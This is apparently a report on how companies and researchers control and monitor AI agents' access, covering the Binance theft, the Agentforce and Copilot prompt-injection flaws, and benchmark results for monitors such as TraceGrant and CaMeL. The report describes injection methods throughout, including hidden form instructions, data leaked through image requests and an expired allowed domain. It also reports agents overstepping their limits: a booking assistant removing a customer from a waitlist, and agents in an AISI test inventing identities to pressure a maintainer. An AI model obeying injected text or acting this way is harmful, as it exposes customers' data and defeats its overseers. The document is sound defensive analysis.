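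An AI tool played a more direct part in the theft of about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026, but it is unclear how much it contributed. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes the company's incident report. In June an engineer on the wallet team downloaded a compromised developer tool. Binance replaced his computer and reset his credentials, but the attackers had already learned about his colleagues. In September they approached another engineer with a fake job offer and persuaded him to download a coding test containing malware.

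On 20 October the attackers used the second engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to run a script against the service that signs transactions from Binance's wallets. Within four minutes they had taken more than 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP from five wallets, and then they moved on to bitcoin and other currencies.

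The day after the theft, Binance's *Security Incident Update* reported no evidence that any wallet's private key had leaked. The attackers apparently didn't need one, because they had employees' credentials and could submit withdrawals through a signing service already authorized to make them. Ori Segal, chief executive of the security company Cybore, told The Jerusalem Post (*Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*) that every step was conventional apart from the AI tool. He listed reused credentials and an overly broad deployment permission among the causes.

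Public accounts of the theft don't establish what the AI tool did on 20 October. Its model's output may have affected the theft, or the attackers may only have used the tool as a convenient route to other computers. In either case, a tool that helps someone move from one engineer's computer to two others has a large blast radius.

Binance was also slow to cut access. Greig (2026), in *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft*, reports that the first transfers, worth almost $400 million, triggered an alert and an investigation. Another $1.4 billion in bitcoin left afterwards. Binance said it lost time because it had to devise procedures for revoking access during the attack. With help from other platforms, it froze about $2.85 billion, or 45% of the total. Someone who misdirects an email usually can't get this kind of help from outside institutions.

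### Harm that depends on the agent's choices

An attacker could exploit a flaw in Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for building AI agents, without stealing a credential. The security company Noma reported the flaw to Salesforce on 28 July 2025, and it became public in September. The Hacker News (2025) gives its severity as 9.4 out of 10. It affected companies that used Agentforce with Salesforce's Web-to-Lead form, which lets members of the public send a company their details.

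*Semantic transactions* describes how an outsider could hide instructions in the form's description field, which accepted up to 42,000 characters. When an employee later asked the agent to process the enquiry, the agent followed the instructions, retrieved customer records and put them into a request for an image on a website the outsider controlled. Salesforce allowed such requests only to trusted sites, but its list included an expired domain, which Noma bought for five dollars.

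The damage would have depended on the agent's permission to read customer records and its ability to request an image from outside. It would also have depended on the model obeying the text it read, since a conventional program could have copied the same 42,000 characters into a database without obeying any of them. In a demonstration, Noma's researchers showed that this path existed, but not that anyone lost data through it.

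Willison calls this a classic case of the lethal trifecta. It also shows that his remedy needs upkeep, because Salesforce had restricted where the agent could send data but let the list of allowed addresses go out of date. Salesforce fixed the flaw in September by enforcing a stricter list of trusted addresses and, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed*, securing the expired domain. Another research team, Aim Labs, found a similar flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, where the instructions arrived by email and the data again left in a request for an image. Microsoft fixed that flaw in June 2025.

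An agent can also cause harm without an attacker. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) relays an ABC News report about an AI assistant that a user had asked to book gym classes. The assistant made unapproved changes in the booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym permitted. It also removed another customer from a waiting list without the user's explicit approval, and it could not undo the removal. The directorate cites this as an example of specification gaming, in which an agent technically achieves a goal in a way that conflicts with what the user intended.

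The agent's own choice was the immediate cause, but the directorate doesn't say in its short account which permission let it act. The booking system may have accepted a change to one customer's place from another customer's login. That would be an ordinary access-control fault, and checking each request properly would have stopped the change. This explanation fits the directorate's advice to online services, which includes scanning software for flaws and authenticating users appropriately.

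Agents took more serious unrequested actions during a test in July 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), in its *Incident Report*, describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge with seven models. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organizations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, across nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs.

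In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project and invented identities to pressure the human maintainer, who refused to accept it. AISI has found no real-world harm from any of the 19 actions, but it says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on people being alert.

The agents could take these actions because AISI had deliberately given them open internet access so that they could download tools. AISI had also switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. The agents did not break out of their sandbox, the isolated environment that separated them from AISI's other systems. In *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, Bhushan (2026), who designs authorization systems for companies, calls this an authority failure because the agents could do more than their task entitled them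 to.

The agents' own decisions mattered, since nobody had told them to deceive anyone. The setup also contributed, because in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge within the intended limits. But the behaviour also appeared in runs where the agent had the instructions it needed. AISI had not explicitly forbidden the agents to use the internet in this way, and it is still unsure when they understood that their actions were real.

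AISI stopped every run within an hour of the first alert on 28 July, but the behaviour had begun on 25 July. AISI had no live monitor on the evaluation, so the alert came from general monitoring that detected unusual network traffic. A faster shutdown would have made little difference, because most of the time in which the agents could do harm had passed before anyone noticed.

One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used them. A map of which agents had permission to call each other would not have included this connection, because it ran through a public website.

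OpenAI and Anthropic also disclosed in 2026 that agents had left test environments and gained unauthorized access to outside systems. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* notes that these incidents are similar to AISI's findings.

### Why incidents don't give a rate

A company can't calculate from these cases how often its own agent is likely to cause harm, because it would need to know both the number of harmful events and the number of tasks that agents carried out. AISI does report the total number of runs, but its rate of 10 in 122 comes from a difficult hacking exercise with filters off and the internet open. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other settings.

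Reported incidents are also unrepresentative. Security companies look for flaws that will attract attention, and the gym booking became public because journalists wrote about it. If the shop's agent wrongly refunds £40, the customer has little reason to complain. If the agent was using Ana's login, the mistaken refund will appear in the log under her name.

Counting entries in an incident database doesn't solve this, because an entry can describe harm that AI prevented. The OECD's *Binance's AI Systems Block Billions in Crypto Scams and Fraud* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents and hazards, concerns $10.53 billion in risky funds that Binance's AI systems reportedly blocked. Counting it together with an entry about the October theft wouldn't produce a useful measure.

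Early accounts can also leave out the agent or tool. Binance's statement on 30 October mentioned an engineer's compromised laptop and access to a service container. Binance mentioned the internal AI tool in a report four days later. Anyone who classified the theft from the first statement would have recorded it as a conventional break-in.

Surveys could show how many companies give their agents shared or long-lived credentials. Okta's overview quotes several percentages about security and AI, but it doesn't give the sample sizes or survey questions alongside them, so they can't support an estimate. Even a well-designed survey would show only how many companies are exposed to a large loss, not how many have had one.

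## How do Google and Cloudflare propose to control access by agents?

A company that can't calculate how often its agents will cause harm can still limit what they may do and monitor them as they work. Google and Cloudflare have each published a general design for this. Valente and Zalewski described Google's, called Beyond Zero, in May 2026. Later that year, Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model* set out the design from Cloudflare, whose network carries and protects traffic for many websites.

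Both designs check every action and keep a partial record of what came before it. Google would use this record to judge whether an action makes sense, while Cloudflare would use it to remove permissions, leaving fewer actions to judge.

Both companies sell products in this area. Google Cloud's *What's new in IAM* includes an "Agent Gateway" that applies policies to traffic between agents and tools. Cloudflare's *WriteGuard* describes controls on agents' changes to data, which the company is testing with selected customers. Silverlock also writes that a "programmable network and compute platform" can put the necessary controls in an agent's path, and Cloudflare sells such a platform.

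### Google's plan to judge each action in context

BeyondCorp, Google's earlier design, mostly decided whether a user could open an application. Beyond Zero checks whether someone may take a particular action on a particular resource, such as exporting one file. The same check applies whether the request comes from a web page, an API or an agent using the Model Context Protocol.

Valente and Zalewski divide the system into four parts:

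1. A "world model" describes the company. AI software builds it from staff records, project records and past usage, and reduces it to short facts, such as "works on customers A, B and C" or "highly confidential".
2. An intake system collects events from servers, laptops and agents. For agents, these include prompts, plans and tool calls.
3. A reasoning engine combines these facts with recent behaviour and returns one of three answers: allow, deny or challenge.
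4. A challenge service asks for more evidence, such as a written reason, a touch on a security key, a manager's approval or a selfie. It can also "contain" a user by withdrawing some or all of her access, sometimes until the security team has interviewed her.

Fixed rules, which Valente and Zalewski call "the floor", apply to every request. The AI engine adds checks when behaviour is unusual or the stakes are high.

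Running a full AI analysis before every request would take too long, so the system does most of its reasoning in advance. When a request arrives, the fast part of the engine looks up stored facts and applies rules to them. A slower part examines longer stretches of activity, before and after an action. For example, it might notice that an employee has opened 500% more files than her colleagues. Its findings become stored facts that can affect her next request, even in another application.

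In one of the paper's examples, a system administrator logs in as usual but looks up basic questions that any experienced employee could answer. He then starts a rapid series of risky operations. The system has stored the searches as a sign of risk, so it stops him and prompts him to touch his security key. A check on the operations alone would not have connected them to the searches. However, a newly hired administrator might look just as suspicious.

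Valente and Zalewski expect the slower analysis to take minutes, and in that time an agent could copy thousands of customer records unless a fixed limit stops it.

### SalesGenie asks for the strategy document

The paper's main example is SalesGenie, an internal agent with permission to read sales reports.

1. An employee gives SalesGenie a prompt, and it tries to query a highly sensitive planning document in Google Drive.
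2. Under BeyondCorp, the request succeeds. The employee and the agent both have valid certificates, and both may read sales reports.
3. Under Beyond Zero, the engine looks up more facts. The employee works only on financial services accounts in the Northeast and has recently tried to open other material unrelated to her work. The document is in the highest category of sensitivity, and usually only the strategy and finance teams open it.
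4. A policy requires a relevant work assignment for such documents. The employee has none, so the system asks her to confirm that she intended the agent's request and to get approval from the team that owns the document.
5. The slower analysis reviews her recent activity and may find signs that she has tried to take data out of the company. She fails the challenges, and the system contains her.

If a prompt injection had caused the query, an honest employee could stop it at step 4 by saying she never asked for the document.

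But the rule that triggers the challenges is fixed and based on work assignments. An ordinary access list on the document might have blocked the request too, but Valente and Zalewski say only that such lists are too coarse. They also don't explain why the sales employee's agent in their example could reach the company's most sensitive plans. The AI labels the document and works out who is assigned to what before the request, then looks for signs of theft afterwards. This could help a company with millions of unlabelled documents, provided the labels are right.

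### Cloudflare's shrinking permissions

Silverlock's main proposal is to "make the agent's capability smaller, so there is less to judge". The unit of control is a single task, including any work the agent passes to helpers. Someone writes a template for each kind of task, such as "reconciliation may read these three tables and post to this channel". When a task starts, the system works out its ceiling, the largest set of permissions it can ever have:

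$$C_0 = T \cap P \cap A \cap R$$

Here $T$ is the template, $P$ is what the person behind the task may do, $A$ is what the agent service may do, and $R$ is what the data's owners and the organization's policy allow. The task gets only permissions that appear in all four sets. From then on, the set can stay the same or shrink:

$$C_0 \supseteq C_1 \supseteq C_2 \supseteq \dots$$

Neither the agent nor a person can restore a permission during the task. Work that needs more permissions has to start as a new task with its own authorization.

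The agent's credential names the agent, the person and the task, and it expires no later than the task does. Like a DPoP token, it works only with a key that the harness holds, and the proof that the harness holds this key doesn't cover the body of a request. The harness therefore finalizes the complete request, including details such as the recipient, before checking it, and then sends exactly what it checked.

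Two separate controls enforce the limits, so a bug in one should not disable the other. The harness checks each tool call and can distinguish reading a record from changing it. The network checks outgoing connections. It can often identify little more than their destination, but it can catch a program that bypasses the harness and opens its own connection. Both controls rely on the same policy and the same record of the task's permissions, so Silverlock requires them to block requests if that shared system fails.

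The Trust Ratchet is the part of the design that removes permissions. A policy lists certain events in advance, such as reading protected data, and the permissions that each event removes. A task can also start restricted if its prompt or restored memory contains protected material. If the system can't classify that material, the task must start restricted or not at all.

### One night's reconciliation

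Silverlock's example is an agent that checks a finance team's accounts every night. It compares a report from a payment processor with two internal ledgers and posts a summary to the team's chat channel. It can also contact the processor's support desk about certain exceptions.

1. Before the agent runs, the system sets a ceiling that lasts ten minutes. It covers the report, the two ledgers, the support desk and one kind of summary, with a fixed recipient. The agent has no general tool for sending messages or opening web pages.
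2. The agent requests the report. The harness receives it, but policy classes it as protected, so the harness doesn't show it to the model yet.
3. The Trust Ratchet moves the task from "Baseline" to "Restricted". This removes access to the processor and its support desk but keeps the ledgers and the summary.
4. Every control switches to the new rules and deletes its stored decisions. The harness cancels work that began under the old rules or lets it finish. The network closes open connections or authorizes them again.
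5. Each control confirms the switch. If a confirmation is missing or late, the harness keeps the report back.
6. Once all the confirmations have arrived, the model receives the report and reads the ledgers. A note in one ledger contains a prompt injection telling it to attach the full account history to a support case.
7. The agent tries to do so, and the harness refuses. The network would also refuse a direct connection to the support desk. The log records the denials.
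8. A separate program checks the agent's result, which may contain only a status and numerical totals, and stores it under an identifier. The agent can post the stored result to the finance channel but can't add any text.

Steps 4 and 5 matter because an agent can do several things at once. If it had opened a connection to the support desk before requesting the report, and the system checked only new connections, the agent could still leak the report through the old one. Letting an earlier request finish is less risky, since the model had not seen the report when it wrote that request. Parallel events could also cause conflicting changes to the task's permissions, so the system processes updates one at a time. If data arrives as a stream, the harness must apply the restrictions before the first piece reaches the model. If the harness needs the content to classify the data, it holds back the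 whole stream.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* gives some formal support for the timing. It describes an agent that reads an untrusted email, then a secret, and only then gives up its ability to send. In the gap between the last two steps, an instruction in the email can make the agent send the secret. Holding the report back closes the same gap in Silverlock's design.

The paper also proves that an injection can't add leaks of its own if every tool it could use is permanently removed when the agent first reads untrusted text. The proof assumes that each injection causes a single tool call and that the agent's plan was fixed before it read anything untrusted, so it doesn't cover agents whose model chooses every step. The paper's trigger is untrusted text, whereas Silverlock's is usually protected data. Under Cloudflare's design, an agent that has read only a malicious email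 could therefore still misuse its other tools, though it would have no protected data to leak.

### Where the designs differ

| | Beyond Zero | Agent Access Model |
|---|---|---|
| What it remembers | Behaviour of people and agents across tasks and applications | Which listed events have happened in this task |
| Who sets the limits | People write fixed rules, and AI supplies facts and extra checks | People approve a template for each kind of task |
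| What happens in an unforeseen case | The engine can allow, deny or challenge the action | The harness denies the action |
| What has to be reliable | The rules, the AI's labels and its judgements | The templates, the data labels and both enforcement controls |

Suppose the shop's courier goes on strike and the support agent wants to check whether another warehouse has a kettle in stock. The template for support tickets doesn't mention stock, so Cloudflare's design would refuse the request, and the customer would have to wait for an employee. Google's design might allow the request or ask Ana to confirm it. This is more helpful during the day, but a confirmation request that nobody answers at three in the morning has the same effect as a refusal.

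Cloudflare's templates can improve between tasks. If a permission goes unused in many successful runs, the system suggests removing it. If tasks repeatedly fail when a request is refused, the system may suggest adding the permission. A person decides whether to make each change, because an attacker could repeat a forbidden action until it looked routine, and a permission unused for months might be there for emergencies.

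The suggestions draw on the Agent Activity Log, which collects records from the controls around the model. Each record shows whether an action read, created, changed or deleted data, how much data it involved, and which task and person it belonged to. The shop could use the log to find customer records that agents had opened for Ana, but the log has gaps where traffic is encrypted or an action bypasses the controls.

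Google wants to examine more of what the agent writes. Beyond Zero collects prompts and plans, and Valente and Zalewski call for a standard way to analyse agents' reasoning as they work. Silverlock would accept a model's own account as additional evidence but never as a substitute for the log, because an attacker who can influence an agent's actions can also influence its explanation of them.

### Who shapes the agent's apparent intent?

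Silverlock makes the same objection to basing access on inferred intent. An attacker can shape the apparent intent through the text the agent reads. For example, an attacker might falsely write in a ticket that Ana needs the last fifty orders checked for an audit. If the agent accepts this, its plan will describe an audit, and its request for fifty orders will fit the plan. A system that compares the request with the plan may find nothing wrong.

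Google responds that the fixed rules still apply. If a rule bars the support agent from exporting customer records, a convincing story about an audit doesn't change it. But the rules only cover actions that someone thought to forbid, so the engine's judgement is the main defence against everything else.

The fixed rules that serve as a floor also depend partly on AI. A rule about highly confidential documents protects only documents with that label, and in Google's design AI helps to assign the labels. Valente and Zalewski also envisage later versions that skip some security-key checks when behaviour looks normal. An attacker who fooled such a version would remove an existing protection, which is worse than avoiding an extra one.

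Cloudflare's design also depends on labels. The Trust Ratchet removes permissions predictably, but only after the system recognizes an event on its list. If the system labels a customer's home address as harmless, the agent can still email strangers.

Vigfusson (2026) makes another criticism in *Google Beyond Zero makes intent the security boundary*, arguing that inference can't prove who is behind an action. He is a founder of Keystrike, which sells cryptographic evidence linking actions to people. He would still use inference to judge whether an action suits the task, and he accepts that proof of a person's involvement doesn't make an action harmless.

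There is some experimental evidence that attackers can mislead an AI reviewer in this way. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, simulated a company based on Google's public descriptions of its infrastructure and had language models review security alerts. The models dismissed 90% of the false alarms, but also 31–44% of the attacks. They dismissed more of the attacks when attackers wrote cover stories into fields they controlled.

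Canale then added a fixed policy that sent the riskiest alerts straight to human analysts, so about 80% of the detected attacks reached them regardless of what the model decided. In three simulated worlds, Google's Gemini 4 dismissed none of the 25 attacks left for it to judge, but it dismissed four in three new worlds. The complete system caught 61% of attacks in the first three worlds and 57% in the new ones, but only 17% of attacks of types that Canale had excluded from tuning.

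The results support both Silverlock's concern about attacker-controlled text and Google's decision to combine AI with fixed rules. However, this test did not include Beyond Zero, which would approve actions as well as investigate them.

### Which composition failures can memory stop?

Both designs could enforce the shop's rule against emailing an unverified address after opening a customer record. With the Trust Ratchet, opening a record could remove the agent's ability to email any address not on file. Beyond Zero could block the email if someone wrote the rule and the fast part of the engine had an up-to-date record of what the agent had opened. Without such a rule, Beyond Zero would block the email only if the engine flagged it as suspicious.

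A ratchet doesn't automatically add up small disclosures. The policy would have to list "has reached the agreed limit" as an event, and a control would have to track the total. Beyond Zero already checks for unusual volumes, but an employee can exceed what a customer agreed to share while behaving much like her colleagues.

Google's design has an advantage when an attack is spread over many tasks. Cloudflare's ratchet restricts each task separately, so an attacker who submits a new ticket every minute gets a new ceiling each time. Cloudflare's log would contain the pattern, but the ratchet wouldn't act on it. Google's Beyond Zero is meant to connect behaviour across tasks, although it might need several tickets before it detected anything.

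Neither design, as published, solves the calendar problem, in which the agent offers slot 10 or slot 11 depending on the confidential reason for another appointment. The ratchet could block email and web access after the agent reads the calendar, but it must leave some way to propose a time. Even if the agent could send only a slot number, its choice between the two could leak the reason. Silverlock acknowledges that the ratchet doesn't prove every permitted output safe. Cloudflare's ceiling could prevent the leak if the template gave the agent only a list of free and busy slots.

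Beyond Zero stores activity from many runs, so the proof by Pandey and colleagues about single-run monitors doesn't automatically apply to it. But Valente and Zalewski describe comparing people's activity with their colleagues' activity and their own habits. They don't describe comparing matched runs, which is needed to find the calendar leak.

A task-wide ceiling on permissions can leave an agent with permissions it has finished using. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *CreepScope*, using a small language model in a simulated mail system. The agent had to read a message, draft a reply, send it and archive the original. After sending the reply, it received a malicious delivery receipt containing an instruction to send a second message to an outsider. The agent sent that message in all nine attacks in which it kept its permission to send, and in none of the three in which each permission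 expired after its step. It finished its required work every time.

The expiring permissions relied on the researchers' list of correct steps, which a real system wouldn't have for an unpredictable task. Under Cloudflare's design, a template could stop this attack by fixing the recipient, as in the reconciliation example, or by removing the permission to send after the first message.

### Legitimate work that the controls block

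Silverlock concedes that broad restrictions will block harmless activity along with attacks, especially while data labels and lists of approved destinations are still crude. In the reconciliation example, the agent may contact the processor's support desk about exceptions, but it would presumably find most exceptions only by comparing the report with the ledgers, and by then it has lost access to the support desk. It would need a new task, and that task would also start out restricted if it received protected data, unless an authorized step had first lowered the data's classification.

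Agents that serve people with different permissions are even harder to control. Cloudflare's design gives each task a single authority, either one person's or another fixed in advance, so these agents must keep each person's work separate or use only what everyone is allowed to see. Silverlock says he doesn't know of a widely deployed system that completely solves this problem.

Security software that grants too few permissions also causes failures. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, trained a small model to predict which of 15 permissions an office task needed. Compared with granting every permission, limiting permissions by department removed 27.9% of the risk-weighted exposure. Adding the model's predictions raised this to 84.4%, but 21 of the 100 test tasks lost at least one permission they needed, exceeding the 10% maximum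 Noyan had set before the test.

The 84.4% figure overstates the benefit because it also counts needed permissions that the system wrongly removed. In Cloudflare's design, people write the templates, which should work better for a job that is the same every night than for support tickets, which vary much more. A template broad enough for every ticket would give the agent permissions it doesn't need for most of them.

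Google's approach would instead interrupt people and agents with false alarms. *Explainable Adaptive Zero Trust Framework for AWS with Adversarial Robustness Evaluation* (2026) reports a false-alarm rate of 6.7% for a system that scored behaviour on Amazon's cloud. Automated software deployments caused 31% of the false alarms because they made requests much faster than people do. Scoring these deployments separately and using advance notice of travel and maintenance cut the rate to 4.1%.

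Even a rate that low, though tolerable for a person opening a few files, could be a nuisance for an agent that takes many actions. If the rate applied independently to each action, a job with 50 actions would have about an 88% chance of at least one false alarm. The real figure would be lower because false alarms tend to cluster.

### Neither company has published measurements

Neither Google nor Cloudflare has published measurements of how many attacks its design blocks, how often it blocks legitimate work or how much delay it adds. Adkins and Ramamoorthy (2026) write in *Going Beyond Zero* that Google's early internal prototypes and deployments show "improved access abuse detection", but they give no figures. They promise more papers with data from the work but don't say when.

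In comments quoted by the news site InfoQ, Kane Narraway, a security manager at the design software company Canva, supports the goals of the paper by Valente and Zalewski but calls it "aspirational" and notes that Google hasn't built all the components. Other practitioners object that AI decisions are harder to predict, test and audit than fixed rules.

Delay could limit both designs. In Canale's simulation, a language model took 0.9 to 6 seconds to review an alert, which would be far too slow for every request an agent makes. This supports Google's plan to do most of the reasoning in advance. Cloudflare's ratchet applies restrictions without a language model, but it must wait for every control to confirm the change.

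Cloudflare presents the Agent Access Model as a reference architecture, and its product, WriteGuard, covers only part of it. WriteGuard keeps tools that change data switched off until someone allows them, and it records agents' changes in a central log. But agents "run as the user", whereas Silverlock's design gives each task its own credential. On its page for the test programme, Cloudflare reports running WriteGuard on more than 25 internal tool servers, but that number doesn't measure how well the product stops attacks.

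Silverlock suggests starting with one limited agent that handles important data, such as the one that runs the nightly reconciliation. A company that did so could collect some of the missing figures. It could check how many of the denials in the log had blocked legitimate work, plant harmless test instructions in the ledgers to see which got through, and time the job with and without the controls.

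## How well do monitors that track history and data perform in tests?

Researchers have built smaller monitors than Google's or Cloudflare's and published test results. They differ mainly in what they track. Progent applies rules to one tool call at a time. TraceGrant and ToolFence create a contract for the whole task and track how much of it the agent has used. AGATE records approvals, earlier actions and the text an agent has read. CaMeL and Fides label data and keep the labels attached as the agent works.

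In all six, ordinary software makes the routine decisions, so an injected instruction can't persuade the monitor as it might persuade a model.

### Rules for a single call

Progent has its own language for writing rules about tools and their arguments. When the agent proposes a call, Progent checks the arguments against that tool's rule and allows or blocks the call. The rules can change during a task, but Zhou and Zhang note that any change that adds permissions needs approval.

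Rules of this kind are hard to apply to a support desk. The shop's customers use many different mail providers, so a fixed list of recipients won't work. The rule has to specify the right address for each ticket, and something has to find that address first.

### A contract for the task

*TraceGrant* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that handles values nobody knows when a task starts. For example, Ana might ask the support agent to answer ticket 812 by writing to the address in the customer's record.

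1. Before the agent reads anything, a language model turns Ana's request into a contract. It permits one email and states that the recipient must come from the email field of the record linked to the ticket.
2. Ordinary software checks the contract for faults, such as a sensitive argument with no permitted source, and rejects it if it finds one.
3. The agent reads the ticket and looks up the customer. The monitor accepts the email field as evidence because it came from the right tool, query and field. The model can still use everything else it has read, but nothing else can justify a recipient.
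4. The agent proposes the email. The monitor checks that an email is due at this point, that the recipient matches the evidence, and that the agent hasn't already sent one. It then issues a single-use certificate for that exact call.
5. When the mail server replies, the monitor compares the result with the certificate. It accepts the agent's claim to have finished only when every required step has succeeded.

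ToolFence (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) works in much the same way but also checks calls that only read data. If the contract lacks a step the agent needs, a separate language model can approve a new permission. This model receives Ana's request and the general form of the permission, such as "email an address taken from the customer record", but not the actual address. The call must then pass the ordinary checks.

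### A record of approvals and sources

*AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) bases its decisions on settings that the company writes and approvals that people give through the harness, without using a language model.

1. When Ana approves a call, AGATE stores a fingerprint of the tool and its exact arguments. By default, the approval lasts 30 minutes and covers three uses.
2. As the agent reads tickets and records, AGATE stores fingerprints of 12-character fragments and notes where each came from.
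3. When the agent proposes an email, AGATE looks for a setting or a live approval that covers it. A sentence in a ticket claiming that Ana has approved something doesn't count.
4. AGATE also compares the email with the stored fragments and blocks it if a fragment may not go to that destination.
5. If the agent repeats an action on the same target, AGATE asks for a new approval.

### Labels that stay with the data

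CaMeL divides the work between two models. One plans the task without seeing any untrusted text, and the other reads that text but cannot influence the plan.

1. From Ana's request alone, the planning model writes a short program: read ticket 812, look up its customer, draft a reply, and send it to the address on record.
2. An interpreter runs the program and labels each value with its source and the people who may read it.
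3. The second model reads the ticket and reports what the customer wants. An injected instruction could distort this report but couldn't add a line to the program.
4. Before sending the email, the interpreter checks the labels on the recipient and the text against a policy.

Fides lets the agent choose its steps as it goes. It labels everything the agent reads by how trustworthy and how confidential it is, and checks those labels before any consequential action.

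Labels need exceptions. Every ticket is untrusted, so a rule against acting on untrusted text would stop the support agent from answering anyone. Customer records are confidential, but customers may see their own. Zhou and Zhang distinguish endorsement, which lets less trusted data influence a protected decision, from declassification, which permits the release of restricted data. Someone has to write both kinds of exception, and one that is too broad allows data flows that the labels were meant to block.

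### A malicious ticket

Suppose ticket 812 contains a hidden instruction to look up another customer, Maria, and email her home address to an outsider. The researchers did not test this sequence, so the outcomes in the table follow from the published designs, assuming the shop has set each one up sensibly. All six designs let the agent read the ticket.

| | Looking up Maria | Emailing the outsider |
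|---|---|---|
| Progent | Allowed, unless a rule names this ticket's customer | Blocked only if a rule names the right recipient |
| TraceGrant | Allowed | Blocked, because the outsider's address has no accepted source |
| ToolFence | Blocked if the customer number must come from the ticket's own customer field | Blocked, because the outsider's address has no accepted source |
| AGATE | Allowed if the settings list the tool | Blocked if the agent copies Maria's address closely |
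| CaMeL | Not in the program, so it never happens | Not in the program, so it never happens |
| Fides | Depends on the rule for untrusted text | Blocked, because the label on Maria's record excludes the outsider |

TraceGrant allows the lookup because it controls only actions that change or send something. An attacker who was also a customer could take advantage of this by asking for Maria's home address in the reply to his registered email address. The contract permits that email, and TraceGrant screens its text mainly for content such as scripts, commands and passwords, so a home address would probably pass. Liao and colleagues leave the confidentiality of message content to other controls, such as labels. Fides should still block this email, because the attacker isn't allowed to read Maria's record.

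AGATE can fail to block a request that the agent has reworded. In a test with a simulated mailbox, it blocked a request to delete messages permanently, but the agent rewrote the parameters and a later call went through. An agent might get past the fragment check in the same way by writing "number fourteen, Mill Ln" instead of "14 Mill Lane".

*Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026) proposes a common specification for these monitors. A monitor must intercept each action, check it against policy and the session's history, and keep a record that reveals tampering. Some actions are always forbidden. For others, the monitor can use the history to block an action that policy normally allows, or allow one that policy normally blocks. If the history is unclear, the monitor puts the action on hold.

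One of Errico's sample rules blocks email to anyone outside the company once the agent has read personal data. That rule would protect Maria, but it would also block nearly every reply to a customer unless the shop made an exception for the address on record. The specification sets requirements for others to implement, so it isn't evidence that any particular monitor works.

### Results from TraceGrant's designers

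Liao and colleagues ran Progent, CaMeL, Fides and their own system on the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, using two established sets of tests. AgentDojo, from 2024, simulates office, chat, travel and banking tools, and combining its tasks and attacks gave 949 cases. Agent Security Bench (ASB) supplied another 400, each of which adds a malicious tool to the agent's usual ones.

| | AgentDojo: ordinary tasks completed | AgentDojo: attacks that succeeded | ASB: ordinary tasks completed | ASB: attacks that succeeded |
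|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 85.3% | 9.6% | 84.0% | 85.0% |
| Progent | 73.6% | 1.5% | 78.3% | 4.0% |
| CaMeL | 75.3% | 1.5% | 64.0% | 19.0% |
| Fides | 56.9% | 0.4% | Not tested | Not tested |
| TraceGrant | 80.7% | 0% | 80.5% | 0% |

The results stayed at zero when the agent ran on three other models (Gemini 3.6 Flash, Qwen3.7-Plus and GLM-5.2). TraceGrant raised the average time per task from 22.9 to 30.2 seconds on AgentDojo and from 25.0 to 35.1 seconds on ASB. The researchers did not time the other defences.

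This comparison is fairer than most because every system faced the same cases, but TraceGrant's designers ran it. They used the other systems' released code and settings where available, but ran them on a model that those systems' designers had not chosen. Fides has no ASB result because ASB doesn't include the labels Fides needs.

The ASB zero is also less impressive than it looks, because TraceGrant fixed its list of permitted tools before the malicious tool appeared, so no contract could include that tool. Freezing the list is a sensible precaution, but the result is little evidence of how well TraceGrant stops attacks that misuse a permitted tool, as in Maria's case. On AgentDojo, only about 91 of the 949 attacks worked even without a defence, so the other 858 or so barely tested the monitors.

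### Results from ToolFence's designers

Li and colleagues ran a separate comparison, whose main results come from Alibaba's Qwen3-max. They added two more sets of tests. MCPTox hides instructions in tool descriptions, and AgentLAB spreads an attack over several records that the agent reads one after another.

| | Attacks: no defence | Attacks: ToolFence | Attacks: CaMeL | Tasks: no defence | Tasks: ToolFence | Tasks: CaMeL |
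|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 21.2% | 0% | 0% | 66.3% | 64.3% | 43.1% |
| ASB | 40.2% | 4.2% | 10.4% | 71.5% | 67.2% | 45.3% |
| MCPTox | 38.1% | 6.1% | 12.3% | 67.2% | 65.4% | 44.4% |
| AgentLAB | 76.3% | 29.4% | 35.2% | 62.4% | 61.1% | 40.1% |

In 200 AgentDojo cases, the average time was 6.3 seconds without a defence, 10.3 with ToolFence and 81.7 with CaMeL, which calls its models repeatedly to write and run its program.

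The two tables can't reliably be combined to rank ToolFence against TraceGrant, because they use different models and different cases, even where the benchmark has the same name. Li and colleagues used 629 AgentDojo pairs of task and attack, not 949, and averaged over six ways of wording the injection. CaMeL appears in both tables, and on AgentDojo it reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed by about 10 percentage points in one comparison and 23 in the other. In both comparisons, CaMeL stops nearly all of AgentDojo's attacks and completes fewer tasks, but a company couldn't use either to predict how many fewer tasks its own agents would complete.

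Of these tests, AgentLAB is the closest to the problem of harm built from permitted steps, and it is the one on which ToolFence does worst. Attacks succeeded 29.4% of the time with Qwen3-max, 38.3% with Llama 3.3 70B and 20.1% with GPT-4.1-mini. According to Li and colleagues, an attacker who spreads instructions over several records can make a malicious step look necessary for the job, and the reviewing model may then approve a permission that is too broad. The attack texts were fixed in advance and tuned against a different model, so an attacker who tuned them against ToolFence might succeed more often. But all three models are well behind the current best, and newer ones may be harder to mislead.

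### AGATE's partial evidence

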